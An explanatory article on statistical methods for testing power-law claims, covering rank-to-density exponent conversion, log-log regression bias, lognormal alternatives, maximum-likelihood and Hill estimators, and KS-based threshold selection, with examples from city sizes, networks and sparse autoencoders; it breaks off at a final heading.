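# Testing power-law claims against other heavy-tailed distributions, in networks and in neural network interpretability

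## What a power-law claim says, and the three forms it takes

A power law is a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In statistics, the term usually refers to a probability distribution in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. Such distributions spread over a far wider range than the bell curve. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this by comparing human heights with town sizes. The tallest adult man on record measured 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, while New York City had at least 150,000 times as many inhabitants as the smallest American town. The average is therefore useful for heights but not for town sizes.

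Vilfredo Pareto described incomes with a power law at the end of the 19th century. Felix Auerbach did the same for German city populations in 1913, and George Zipf later made the pattern famous for word frequencies. More recent claims concern the links between web pages and several quantities measured inside neural networks. Many of them rest on points that lie near a straight line on logarithmic axes, and statisticians dispute a good number of the claims. The disputes arise partly because "power law" covers three different statements, and the exponent means something different in each.

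### The power-law distribution

A continuous quantity X follows a power law above a threshold x_min if its probability density is

p(x) = C · x^(−α), for x ≥ x_min.

The constant α (alpha) is the density exponent. The formula needs a threshold because it grows without limit as x approaches zero, and because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Often only the largest values, called the upper tail, follow one.

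The constant C makes the total probability equal to one. The integral of x^(−α) from x_min to infinity is x_min^(1−α) / (α − 1), which is finite only if α is above 1. C must therefore equal (α − 1) · x_min^(α−1), and the density becomes

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α).

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, the paper behind the standard testing procedure, that a power law can have an exponent of 1 or less only if its range has an upper limit. For whole-number quantities, such as link counts, a sum replaces the integral, and the normalising constant is one over the Hurwitz zeta function, which is the sum of (n + x_min)^(−α) over n = 0, 1, 2, ….

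The survival function gives the probability of a value at least as large as x. Integrating the density from x upwards yields

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α−1)).

The survival function is also a power law, but its exponent is smaller than the density's by one. Authors quote either exponent, so it is worth checking which one they mean. Pareto's figure of about 1.5 for incomes, for example, is a survival exponent and corresponds to a density exponent of about 2.5.

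A power law is called "scale-free" because it has no characteristic scale. If x becomes b times larger, the density changes by a factor of b^(−α), whatever the starting value of x. With α = 2.5, the density at 20 is 5.7 times lower than at 10, and the density at 20,000 is 5.7 times lower than at 10,000. By contrast, the density of an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 falls by a factor of 2.7 from 10 to 20 and by a factor of e^1000 from 10,000 to 20,000.

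The exponent also determines which averages are finite. The average of x^m is finite only if α exceeds m + 1, because otherwise the integral of x^(m−α) diverges. The mean therefore requires α above 2, in which case it equals x_min · (α − 1) / (α − 2), and the variance requires α above 3. Clauset and colleagues put the typical exponent between 2 and 3, where the mean is finite and the variance is not. When the mean is infinite, any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average never settles as more data arrives. In *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019) drew 133,000 values from a discrete power law with exponent 1.833 and repeated this twenty times. The totals ranged from 2.9 million to 240 million.

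### Distribution claims, rank claims and curve claims

Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, distinguishes laws about frequency distributions, which have a value form and a rank form, from scaling laws, which relate two measured quantities. City data include examples of all three.

A distribution claim is that the probability of a value x falls as x^(−α), where x might be the population of a city picked at random. The data are then a list of city populations, and the analyst assumes that each is an independent draw from the same distribution.

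In a rank claim, the r-th largest value is proportional to r^(−s), where s is the rank exponent. For city populations, Auerbach proposed s = 1, so the sixth-largest city should have one sixth of the population of the largest. Dresden, then sixth in Germany, had 1/6.22 of the population of Berlin. The upper tail is at the left of a rank plot, where the largest values are, but some authors use "tail" for the right-hand end, where the smallest values are.

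A curve claim relates one measured quantity to another by y = c · x^(−β), where β is negative if the curve rises. The economic output of American cities, for instance, grows roughly as population to the power of 1.12. Such a claim involves no probability distribution, so Newman leaves these laws out of his review. His example is Newton's law of gravity, a power law with exponent 2 that describes a force.

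### Sparse autoencoders and eigenspectra

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have made all three kinds of claim. Most of these claims involve sparse autoencoders or eigenspectra.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has its own direction in the dictionary. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. The word "feature" is best kept for the concept a latent may stand for, since the two may not match.

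Activations from many tokens form a cloud of points. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix measure how widely the points spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and these eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, are the eigenspectrum. Researchers also compute eigenspectra for the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) fits straight lines to the 100 largest eigenvalues on logarithmic axes and reports a steeper slope for the dictionary directions than for raw activations.

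Peter and Søgaard (2025) made both kinds of measurement in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the sorted values for three sparse autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The rank exponents were 1.00 to 1.20 for firing frequency and 0.54 to 0.72 for the eigenvalues of the dictionary's covariance matrix. The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Peter and Søgaard use α for the slope of the rank plot, including its minus sign, and not for the density exponent.

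### From rank exponent to density exponent

Suppose that the r-th largest of N values is x = A · r^(−s). Apart from ties, exactly r of the N values are at least as large as x, so the survival function at x is approximately r / N. Solving the rank formula for r gives r = (A / x)^(1/s), and hence

P(X ≥ x) ≈ (1 / N) · (A / x)^(1/s).

The survival function falls as x^(−1/s). Its exponent is also α − 1, so α − 1 = 1/s, and

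α = 1 + 1/s.

A rank plot is the survival function plotted with its axes exchanged, so the two slopes are reciprocals. A steeper rank plot therefore means a smaller density exponent α and a heavier upper tail. A rank exponent of 1 corresponds to α = 2, the boundary for a finite mean, and a rank exponent of 0.5 corresponds to α = 3, the boundary for a finite variance.

The conversion puts the two quantities that Peter and Søgaard measured on opposite sides of the first boundary:

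| Quantity | Rank exponent s | Density exponent α | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency, steepest fit | 1.20 | 1.83 | infinite | infinite |
| Firing frequency, shallowest fit | 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Dictionary eigenvalues, steepest fit | 0.72 | 2.39 | finite | infinite |
| Dictionary eigenvalues, shallowest fit | 0.54 | 2.85 | finite | infinite |

The last two columns apply only to a power law with no upper limit. A latent cannot fire on more than 100% of tokens, so firing frequencies have a finite mean whatever the fitted slope. An exponent of 1.83 can describe them only below that limit.

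The conversion is approximate for counts. Corral and colleagues show that if whole-number sizes follow an exact power law by rank, their probabilities only approach one as size increases. With s = 1.2, the probability is about 8% below the pure power law at size 10 and about 1% below at size 100. This gap matters for latents that fired only a few times in the sample.

### Where the statistical tests apply

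Clauset and colleagues built their procedure for distribution claims. It estimates the exponent and the threshold, measures how far the data depart from the fitted distribution, and compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. Its probability calculations assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution. A good result means that the data are consistent with a power law, but it does not prove that a power law produced them.

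A rank claim can go through the same procedure if the analyst tests the values themselves, not their ranks, and the values are plausible as independent draws. Corral and colleagues generated a million tokens from an exact rank law with s = 1.2 and fitted the ranks by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. Although the data came from a power law, the goodness-of-fit test rejected one at every cut-off they tried, because ranks depend on the sample. An item that is truly the 5,000th most common may come 3,000th in one sample and be missing from the next. When they fitted the sizes instead, the test accepted a power law with α = 1.86 ± 0.01 for sizes of 7 and above, close to the 1.83 expected from the conversion.

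Altmann is more willing to fit ranks. He treats the two forms as legitimate models of different sampling processes, with the value form describing a city picked at random and the rank form describing the city of a person picked at random. The two forms give different exponents on real data. For 3,052 Brazilian cities, the value form gave a rank exponent of 1.00, while the rank form gave 1.08 or 1.19, depending on whether the list of cities ends at the last observed one. Converted to α, these estimates range from 2.00 down to 1.84. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without the method used to fit it. Firing frequencies are available as plain values and are better tested that way. Eigenvalues pose a different problem because they all come from a single matrix and are not independent draws.

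The tests do not apply to curve claims. Someone who trains sparse autoencoders with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents and plots the error against the size has chosen those sizes, so they are not a sample from a distribution and have no upper tail to fit. A curve claim needs a statistical model of the scatter of y around the curve at a given x. The appendix to *Scale-free identity* (2024), a work on social network science, uses regression for relations between two variables and treats the fitting of distributions separately.

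Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, tested power-law claims about both distributions and price as a function of time. They ran the standard procedure on the distributions of account balances and of the sizes of daily price changes, and eight of eleven tests rejected the power law. For price as a function of time, they had to devise other checks. A straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for 96% of the variance in log price, with an exponent of 5.64. But the exponent changed by nearly a factor of three when they moved the date from which time is counted, a choice that doesn't arise with a list of independent values.

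### Why the exponent and the family matter

Researchers most often use an exponent to extrapolate beyond the range of the data, where small differences in its value have large effects. With α = 1.83, about one value in 320 lies a thousand times above the threshold; with α = 2.85, it is about one in 360,000. A lognormal that fits the observed range equally well can give a much smaller fraction still. The exponent also determines the largest items' share of the total. If a rank law with s below 1 covers a very long list, the top fraction q of the items holds about q^(1−s) of the total, so the top 1% holds about 12% at s = 0.54 and 28% at s = 0.72. Researchers also infer causes from the shape of a distribution, but a good fit does not identify the mechanism, though a clear rejection can count against one. Growth at random rates that do not depend on size produces a lognormal, and the same process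 with a barrier that stops small items from shrinking further produces a power law. Altmann lists preferential growth and optimisation among the other routes to a power law.

Work on sparse autoencoders already relies on such assumptions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data for evaluating sparse autoencoders. The frequencies of the true features follow a rank law by default, with uniform, linear and constant alternatives. The choice affects the results because autoencoders have difficulty learning very rare features, while very common ones dominate the reconstruction error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) combines a rank claim and a curve claim in one calculation. Feature frequency falls with rank exponent s, and the error on a feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents represent it. If β is larger than s − 1, the number of features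 the dictionary captures grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/s), because extra latents accumulate on already common features. With β = 0.1, doubling the dictionary doubles the number of captured features at s = 1.05, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 at s = 1.5.

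## Why a straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence

Since Pareto's time, researchers have usually obtained exponents by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. If p(x) = C · x^(−α), then

ln p(x) = ln C − α · ln x,

so a plot of ln p against ln x is a straight line with slope −α. The analyst sorts the data into bins, counts the values in each bin, and plots the counts on logarithmic axes. Least squares then finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope gives α. The R-squared (R²) of the fit, which is the share of the vertical variance that the line accounts for, often serves as proof that the data follow a power law. Some analysts fit the line to the survival function or to a rank plot instead. The method can give a badly wrong exponent, and a high R² says little about which distribution produced the data.

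### Errors from the histogram

Large values are rare, so the right-hand end of the histogram is noisy. Newman drew a million values from a power law with α = 2.5 and a threshold of 1, and counted them in bins of width 0.1. The expected count is about 474 in a bin near x = 10, 1.5 near x = 100 and 0.005 near x = 1,000. About 32 values should exceed 1,000, and nearly all of them will be alone in their bins. A bin near 1,000 that holds one value has about 200 times its expected count, while the empty bins around it drop out of the fit because zero has no logarithm. The remaining points level off at a count of one, which makes the fitted line too shallow. Newman's line gave α = 2.26 ± 0.02 instead of 2.5.

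Least squares also gives every bin the same weight, even though a count of 10,000 varies by about 1% from sample to sample and a bin with an expected count of 1 may easily hold 0 or 3. The usual formula for the standard error of the slope assumes normally distributed noise around the line. Clauset and colleagues point out that the noise in the counts is roughly normal but the noise in their logarithms is not, so the formula does not apply.

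Bins that widen in proportion to x reduce the noise. The analyst must divide each count by the width of its bin, or the slope comes out as −(α − 1) instead of −α. The expected number of values per bin falls from left to right whenever α is above 1, so the last bins are still the noisiest.

Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, measured the resulting bias. They drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5, estimated the exponent in several ways, and repeated the experiment 50 times. A line fitted to the full histogram gave an average of 1.590, 36% too low. A line fitted to bins that doubled in width gave 1.777, 29% too low. Maximum likelihood gave 2.500. Clauset and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one sample of 10,000 whole numbers and one of 10,000 continuous values, again with a true exponent of 2.5. The table shows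 their results beside the 50-run averages.

| Method | Whole numbers, average of 50 samples | Whole numbers, one sample | Continuous values, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 1.590 | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Line through histogram, widening bins | 1.777 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| Line through first five points of histogram | 2.500 | not tried | not tried |
| Line through cumulative histogram, equal bins | not tried | 2.37 | 2.480 |
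| Line through rank plot | not tried | 2.570 | 2.487 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.500 | 2.49 | 2.50 |

Lines fitted to whole histograms all give exponents below 2, which would imply an infinite mean, but the true mean of the continuous distribution is 3. The reported error bars are too small to reflect this bias. The estimate of 1.19, for example, had an uncertainty of 0.02.

The line through the first five points did well because about 96% of the draws are numbers from 1 to 5, so those counts are large and stable. It was still less precise than maximum likelihood, with a standard deviation of 0.045 against 0.017, and would need about seven times as much data to match it. It also depends on the power law starting at 1, because when only the upper tail follows a power law, the first five points lie outside that tail.

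### Rank plots and their error bars

A cumulative plot needs no bins, and Newman recommends it for displaying data. The exponents fitted to it in the table are much closer to the true values, but its points are not independent. For whole numbers, P(X ≥ x) equals P(X ≥ x + 1) plus the probability of x, so neighbouring points share almost all their data. Regression assumes the points are independent, so the error it gives is far too small.

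The rank-plot estimate for continuous data, 2.4869, had a reported standard error of 0.0003. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2007), in *Rank-1/2*, showed that the correct standard error for a survival exponent ζ estimated from n values is approximately ζ · √(2/n). With ζ = 1.5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.021, about 70 times the reported figure. The estimate is therefore well within one standard error of 2.5, although it would be more than 40 standard errors away if the reported figure were correct. They also recommend regressing log(rank − 1/2) instead of log(rank) on log size, which removes most of the bias in small samples.

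With these corrections, the rank plot is a reasonable way to estimate an exponent when the tail is a power law. When the tail only approaches a power law, *On Zipf's law and the bias of Zipf regressions* finds that, in the leading class of such distributions, ordinary rank regression is biased towards a rank exponent of 1, the value urban economists usually hope to confirm.

The fitted line is also generally not a proper probability distribution, because the total probability it implies is not 1. A survival function must equal 1 at the threshold, since every value in the tail is at least that large. Once the threshold is known, a power law has only one free parameter, because α determines the constant C. A regression line has two, a slope and an intercept, and the fit doesn't require the line to equal 1 at the threshold.

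### Why sorted data give a high R²

A rank plot sorts values from largest to smallest, so the points never rise, and they usually span several powers of ten. R² is the share of this spread that a fitted line accounts for, and a line that follows the general descent accounts for most of it even if the points form a curve.

Candeal, Montañés and Olloqui (2001), in *Spurious Zipf's Law*, got nearly straight log-log plots from data with no heavy tail. They drew independent values from the positive half of a normal distribution and regressed log rank on log size. For samples of 25 to 1,000 values, the average R² was close to 1 and the slope was near −2/3.

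They then fitted only the largest values, repeating the fit as they added one value at a time. Many studies of city sizes also drop the smaller cities, and the slope depends on how many the analyst keeps. In 76.1% of samples of 150 values, some cut-off gave a slope within 0.01 of −1, the value Auerbach proposed for cities. Every sample of 1,000 values had such a cut-off. An analyst who chooses the cut-off by eye can therefore find Auerbach's law in data drawn from half of a bell curve.

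Candeal and colleagues recommend checking the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is close to zero when neighbouring residuals are strongly correlated. But sorting correlates the residuals even when the data follow a power law, so a low value does not rule one out. The same problem affects sparse autoencoder papers that report R² for sorted firing frequencies.

### The rival distributions and their slopes

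Several other distributions look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm has a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is

p(x) = 1 / (x · σ · √(2π)) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

A stretched exponential has the survival function

P(X ≥ x) = exp(−(x/c)^b),

where c sets the scale and b lies between 0 and 1. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, which is the case b = 1. A power law with cutoff is a power law multiplied by e^(−λx), so values well above 1/λ are much rarer than the power law alone would predict. To compare these distributions with a power law above a threshold, analysts rescale each density so that the probability above x_min equals one. This changes the constant but not the shape.

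The slope of ln p against ln x at a given point describes the shape:

| Distribution | Density, up to a constant | Slope on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | x^(−α) | −α |
| Lognormal | (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)) | −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ² |
| Stretched exponential | x^(b−1) · exp(−(x/c)^b) | b − 1 − b · (x/c)^b |
| Power law with cutoff | x^(−α) · e^(−λx) | −α − λx |

Only the power law has a constant slope. The others become steeper as x grows, but the change can be slow. With b = 0.2, for example, the slope of the stretched exponential goes from −1.0 at x = c to only −1.3 at x = 100c. A power law with cutoff is almost straight until x approaches 1/λ.

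The lognormal slope follows from the logarithm of the density,

ln p(x) = −ln x − (ln x − μ)² / (2σ²) − ln(σ√(2π)).

On a log-log plot, a lognormal density has slope −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ². When x becomes 100 times larger, ln x increases by 4.6, so the slope falls by 4.6/σ², which is only 0.51 if σ = 3. If μ is also 0, the slope is −1 at x = 1, −1.51 at x = 100 and −2.02 at x = 10,000. Between x = 1 and x = 100, the density falls by a factor of about 325 but stays within a factor of about 1.34 of the straight line joining its two ends. Sampling noise can easily hide such a small bend.

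With σ = 1, by contrast, the slope changes by 4.6 over two decades, and the curve is obvious. The slope also limits which power laws a lognormal can imitate. It equals −α at (α − 1) · σ standard deviations above the mean of ln x. For α = 2.5 and σ = 3, that is 4.5 standard deviations, and only about three values in a million lie beyond it. A wide lognormal therefore resembles a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 over most of its upper half. A lognormal can imitate an exponent of 2.5 within the range of ordinary data only if σ is smaller, and then the plot bends more.

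*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* tests R² on 10,000 values from a wide lognormal distribution (μ = 0, σ = 3). The 5,112 values that were 1 or larger spanned more than four orders of magnitude, and a straight line fitted to them on a log-log plot had an R² of 0.962.

The same work describes a dispute about political blogs. Clay Shirky had claimed in a widely read essay that the number of links to a blog follows a power law, and he drew conclusions about the social organisation of blogging from theories of network growth. When Drezner and Farrell later examined a large set of blogs, the log-log plot was clearly curved, yet a straight-line fit had an R² of 0.898. A lognormal fit nearly the whole curve.

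Small samples make the problem worse. Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 values above a threshold of 15 from each of three distributions: a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. All three plots looked roughly straight. A low R² would be evidence against a power law, but R² is seldom low, whatever the distribution.

Other graphical checks, such as the mean excess plot, have a similar weakness. This plot shows, for each level u, the average amount by which values above u exceed it. For a power law with a finite mean, this average rises in a straight line as u increases, but it also rises for a lognormal. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) gives a lognormal example with σ = 1 in which both the rank plot and the mean excess plot look like those of a power law. It concludes that such plots can be used to reject a power law when they are clearly not straight, but often cannot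 distinguish one from a lognormal.

*A classification of natural and social distributions Part one* (2015) summarises Perline's 2005 distinction between strong, weak and false power laws. A strong power law fits the whole distribution, and a weak one fits only part of it. A false power law is a heavily truncated piece of some other distribution, typically the upper tail of a lognormal. Perline concluded that genuine power laws are rather rare.

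### Similar mechanisms, different distributions

*A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2003) reviews known processes that produce each distribution and finds that a small change in a process's assumptions can switch the result from one to the other.

The best-known route to a power law is preferential attachment, in which new links tend to go to items that already have many. In Mitzenmacher's version, a web grows by one page at a time, and each new page has one link. With probability q the link goes to a page chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it goes to a page chosen in proportion to the number of links that page already receives. Let c_j be the share of pages with j incoming links after the web has grown for a long time. Balancing the pages that gain their j-th link against those that move on to j + 1 gives

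c_j / c_(j−1) = (q + (j − 1)(1 − q)) / (1 + q + j(1 − q)).

For large j the ratio is approximately 1 − α/j, where α = (2 − q)/(1 − q). Successive terms of a power law with exponent α have approximately the same ratio. If half the links are random, α is 3, and as q approaches zero, α approaches 2. Yule used a similar argument in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species, and Simon generalised it in 1955 to words, cities and incomes.

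When a quantity grows multiplicatively at random rates that do not depend on its size, its logarithm is a sum of random terms. The central limit theorem makes that sum approximately normal, so the quantity is approximately lognormal.

Champernowne obtained a power law for incomes by adding a lower limit to this process. In Mitzenmacher's example, a person's income halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3 at each step, but cannot fall below a minimum m. In equilibrium, as many people move up from each income class as move down into it from the class above. Each class therefore holds half as many people as the one below it, and at the class boundaries P(X ≥ x) = m/x, which is a power law with α = 2.

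Variation in age has a similar effect. If every item has grown for the same time, multiplicative growth gives a lognormal. If ages are exponentially distributed, the mixture has a power-law upper tail. In the simplest case, where the logarithm of size has mean 0 and variance t after time t, and the average age is T, the density exponent of the tail is 1 + √(2/T). Huberman and Adamic used this argument to explain the number of pages on websites, since a rapidly growing web has many young sites and few old ones.

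Even random typing can produce a power law. The psychologist Miller imagined a monkey that hits the space bar with probability q and each of n letters with equal probability. Each longer word is less likely, but there are more of them, so word frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, with exponent 1 − ln(1 − q)/ln n. With 26 letters and q = 0.2, the exponent is 1.07, close to the value for real languages. Mandelbrot had derived the same law by assuming that languages convey information efficiently, and Miller's example showed that this assumption is unnecessary. If the letters have unequal probabilities and the analyst counts only words of one fixed, large length, the frequencies are approximately lognormal.

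Mitzenmacher began his review to find out whether computer file sizes follow a power law or a lognormal, and he doubted that a definite answer was possible. He suggested that power laws might be the more robust model, because a lower limit or a random observation time is enough to produce a power law.

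## Estimating the exponent and the threshold

A power-law distribution has two parameters, the density exponent α and the threshold x_min. If the threshold is known, a short formula gives the exponent and its standard error. The threshold is harder to estimate, and an error in it carries over to the exponent without showing up in the usual standard error.

### The maximum-likelihood formula

Suppose that n values x_1, …, x_n lie above a known threshold and are independent draws from a power law. The likelihood of the data is the product of the n densities, and its logarithm is

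ln L = n · ln(α − 1) − n · ln x_min − α · Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

The derivative with respect to α is n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i / x_min). Setting it to zero gives the estimate

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

Clauset and colleagues trace this formula to a 1957 paper by Muniruzzaman. When x follows a power law, ln(x / x_min) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1), so the estimator averages these logarithms, takes the reciprocal and adds one.

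The standard error comes from the curvature of ln L at its peak. If the peak is flat, many exponents explain the data almost equally well and the estimate is imprecise. The second derivative is −n/(α − 1)², which leads to a standard error of

(α̂ − 1) / √n.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of α − 1 has a relative standard error of 1/√n, whatever the exponent. Gabaix and Ibragimov's standard error for a rank regression is √2 times as large, so the regression needs twice as much data for the same precision.

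For example, the natural logarithms of the ten values 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1, 4.5, 7, 14 and 50 add up to 13.41. With a threshold of 1, α̂ = 1 + 10/13.41 = 1.75, and the standard error is 0.75/√10 = 0.24. An interval of two standard errors on each side runs from 1.27 to 2.22, so the mean of the distribution could be finite or infinite. The largest value has limited influence on α̂ because only its logarithm enters the formula. If it were 500 instead of 50, the sample mean would rise from 8.7 to 53.7, but α̂ would fall only to 1.64.

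The estimated exponent is slightly too high on average in small samples. For a threshold fixed in advance, Clauset and colleagues give the estimate's exact mean, (nα − 1)/(n − 1), and standard deviation, n(α − 1)/((n − 1)√(n − 2)). If the true exponent is 1.75, estimates from ten values average 1.83, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb, since the bias is then about 1%. The random error is still large with 50 values. If α = 2.5, the standard error is 0.21, and the 95% interval covers most of the range between 2 and 3 where they place typical exponents.

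The formula returns an exponent for any list of numbers above the threshold, including numbers from an exponential distribution, so neither α̂ nor its standard error indicates whether a power law fits.

### Whole-number data

Link counts and word counts are whole numbers, and the continuous formula can be badly wrong for them. The discrete log-likelihood is

ln L = −n · ln ζ(α, x_min) − α · Σ ln x_i,

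where ζ(α, x_min) is the Hurwitz zeta function. No closed formula gives its maximum, so a computer finds the α that satisfies

ζ′(α, x_min) / ζ(α, x_min) = −(1/n) · Σ ln x_i,

where the prime stands for the derivative with respect to α. The standard error again comes from the curvature and equals 1/√(n · (ζ″/ζ − (ζ′/ζ)²)).

Clauset and colleagues also give an approximation. They treat each whole number as a continuous value rounded to the nearest integer, so that a count of x stands for values from x − 1/2 to x + 1/2. The tail then begins at x_min − 1/2, and

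α̂ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / (x_min − 1/2)).

The continuous formula with the half-integer shift is accurate to about 1% when x_min is 6 or more. Without the shift, it needs an x_min of about 100 for the same accuracy.

The choice between the continuous and discrete formulas matters most at low thresholds. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to their whole-number sample, which had a true exponent of 2.5 and a threshold of 1, they got 4.46. About three quarters of such numbers equal 1 and add nothing to the sum of logarithms, so the sum is too small and the exponent too large. The half-integer formula overcorrects at this threshold and gives about 2.02. When Clauset and colleagues instead rounded their continuous sample down to whole numbers and applied the discrete formula, they got 2.19.

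### The Hill estimator

Statisticians who study extreme values know the continuous formula as the Hill estimator, after Bruce Hill's paper of 1975. Instead of fixing a threshold, the analyst fixes the number k of values to keep and uses the next largest value as the threshold. If X_(1) is the largest value, X_(2) the second largest and so on, the Hill statistic is

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(X_(i) / X_(k+1)), summed over i = 1, …, k.

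H estimates 1/(α − 1), which is the rank exponent s, so α̂ = 1 + 1/H. For the ten values above, H is 1.34.

The formulas are the same, but Hill's method assumes only that the survival function approaches a power law at large values, not that the power law is exact above some threshold. The density C · (x + c)^(−α), for example, never follows a power law exactly but gets closer to one as x grows. For distributions like this, every choice of k introduces some bias, and the bias usually grows as the analyst keeps more data.

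### The cost of a wrong threshold

Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, simulated a distribution that shows the effect of the threshold clearly. In convenient units, the survival function falls as x^(−0.5) from 1 to 4 and as x^(−1) above 4. Half of the values lie above 4, where the density exponent is 2. Three thresholds applied to a sample of 2,000 would give:

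| Threshold | Values kept | Average estimate of α, approximately | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 2,000 | 1.67 | 0.015 |
| 4 (correct) | 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.032 |
| 40 (too high) | 100 | 2.01 | 0.10 |

The low threshold has the smallest standard error but the worst estimate, more than 20 standard errors from the true value. The high threshold gives nearly the right exponent on average but discards 90% of the usable data. Clauset and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with a true threshold of 100. The estimated exponent moved away from the true value quickly as the chosen threshold fell below 100, and slowly as it rose above 100. They consider a slightly high threshold acceptable, but think one that is too low could cause severe errors.

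Analysts have often picked the threshold by eye, at the point where a log-log plot becomes straight. Another visual method is the Hill plot, which shows α̂ for every possible k. The analyst looks for a flat stretch, but often there is none, and statisticians call the worst cases "Hill horror plots". In quantitative finance, researchers commonly keep the largest √n values or the largest tenth. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures and advises against any fixed share. If the data only approach a power law at large values, the share must shrink as the sample grows, or the bias never disappears.

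### Minimising the KS distance

Clauset and colleagues proposed a rule that needs no judgement by eye. It relies on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted model:

1. Take one of the observed values as a candidate threshold and discard everything below it.
2. Estimate α from the remaining values by maximum likelihood.
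3. Calculate the KS distance D between the remaining values and the fitted power law.
4. Repeat this for every candidate, and keep the threshold with the smallest D.

According to *Body and Tail* (2018), Pickands suggested in 1975 that analysts choose the threshold that minimises the distance between the observed tail and a fitted tail model.

The ten values from the earlier example show how D behaves. With a threshold of 1, the largest gap occurs at 1.9. Seven of the ten values are 1.9 or larger, a share of 0.70, while the fitted survival function gives 0.62, so D is 0.08. Raising the threshold hardly changes the exponent but makes D larger:

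| Threshold | Values above it | α̂ | KS distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.75 | 0.080 |
| 1.1 | 9 | 1.72 | 0.114 |
| 1.3 | 8 | 1.73 | 0.117 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 1.74 | 0.173 |

Even when the data come from a power law, the sample differs from the model by chance, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of values kept. Raising the threshold within the power-law range reduces k, so it tends to increase D. Lowering the threshold below that range also increases D, because the data there have a different shape. D should therefore be smallest near the point where the power law begins.

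To test the rule, Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 50,000 values from a distribution with α = 2.5 above the threshold and an exponential curve below it, joined so that the slope was continuous. The rule recovered the threshold well, with a slight tendency to place it too high in continuous data. They recommend about 1,000 values in the tail for a reliable threshold, twenty times their minimum for estimating the exponent alone. They also tested an alternative based on the Bayesian information criterion, which gives every whole number below the threshold its own probability and penalises the extra parameters. It tended to place the threshold too low. Replacing the KS distance with the Anderson-Darling statistic, which gives more weight to the extremes, produced thresholds at least ten times too high.

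Corral and colleagues instead take the lowest threshold at which a goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value above 0.20, which keeps as much data as the test allows. They applied this rule to their twenty samples from a discrete power law with exponent 1.833. The discrete formula gave an average threshold of 1.2 and an exponent of 1.833 ± 0.003, while the continuous formula gave an average threshold of 56 and an exponent of 1.834 ± 0.018. The continuous model fits whole numbers only where the gaps between them are small relative to their size, so its threshold excluded about 98% of the data and its exponent estimates varied six times as much.

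The KS distance depends only on the values above the threshold, so the rule has no penalty for discarding data. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, applied a version of the rule to the vertex degrees (the number of links each vertex has) of four networks in a Stanford collection. This version uses the continuous formula and searches over the number of vertices to keep.

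| Network | Vertices with links | Vertices kept | Share kept | Threshold (links) | α̂ | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routing (CAIDA) | 26,475 | 213 | 0.8% | 42 | 2.10 | 0.08 |
| Enron email | 36,692 | 1,164 | 3.2% | 57 | 2.48 | 0.04 |
| Astrophysics co-authors | 18,771 | 315 | 1.7% | 123 | 4.54 | 0.20 |
| High-energy theory co-authors | 9,875 | 58 | 0.6% | 36 | 7.05 | 0.79 |

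Each exponent describes at most about 3% of the network. Only the email network has the 1,000 tail values that Clauset and colleagues recommend. In the network of high-energy theorists, the exponent depends heavily on the range searched for the threshold. When Wang considered only tails of 162 to 646 vertices, the smallest D occurred at 579 vertices and the exponent was 4.02 instead of 7.05. The reported estimate, α = 7.05 ± 0.79, does not reflect this dependence.

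### What theory says about the selected exponent

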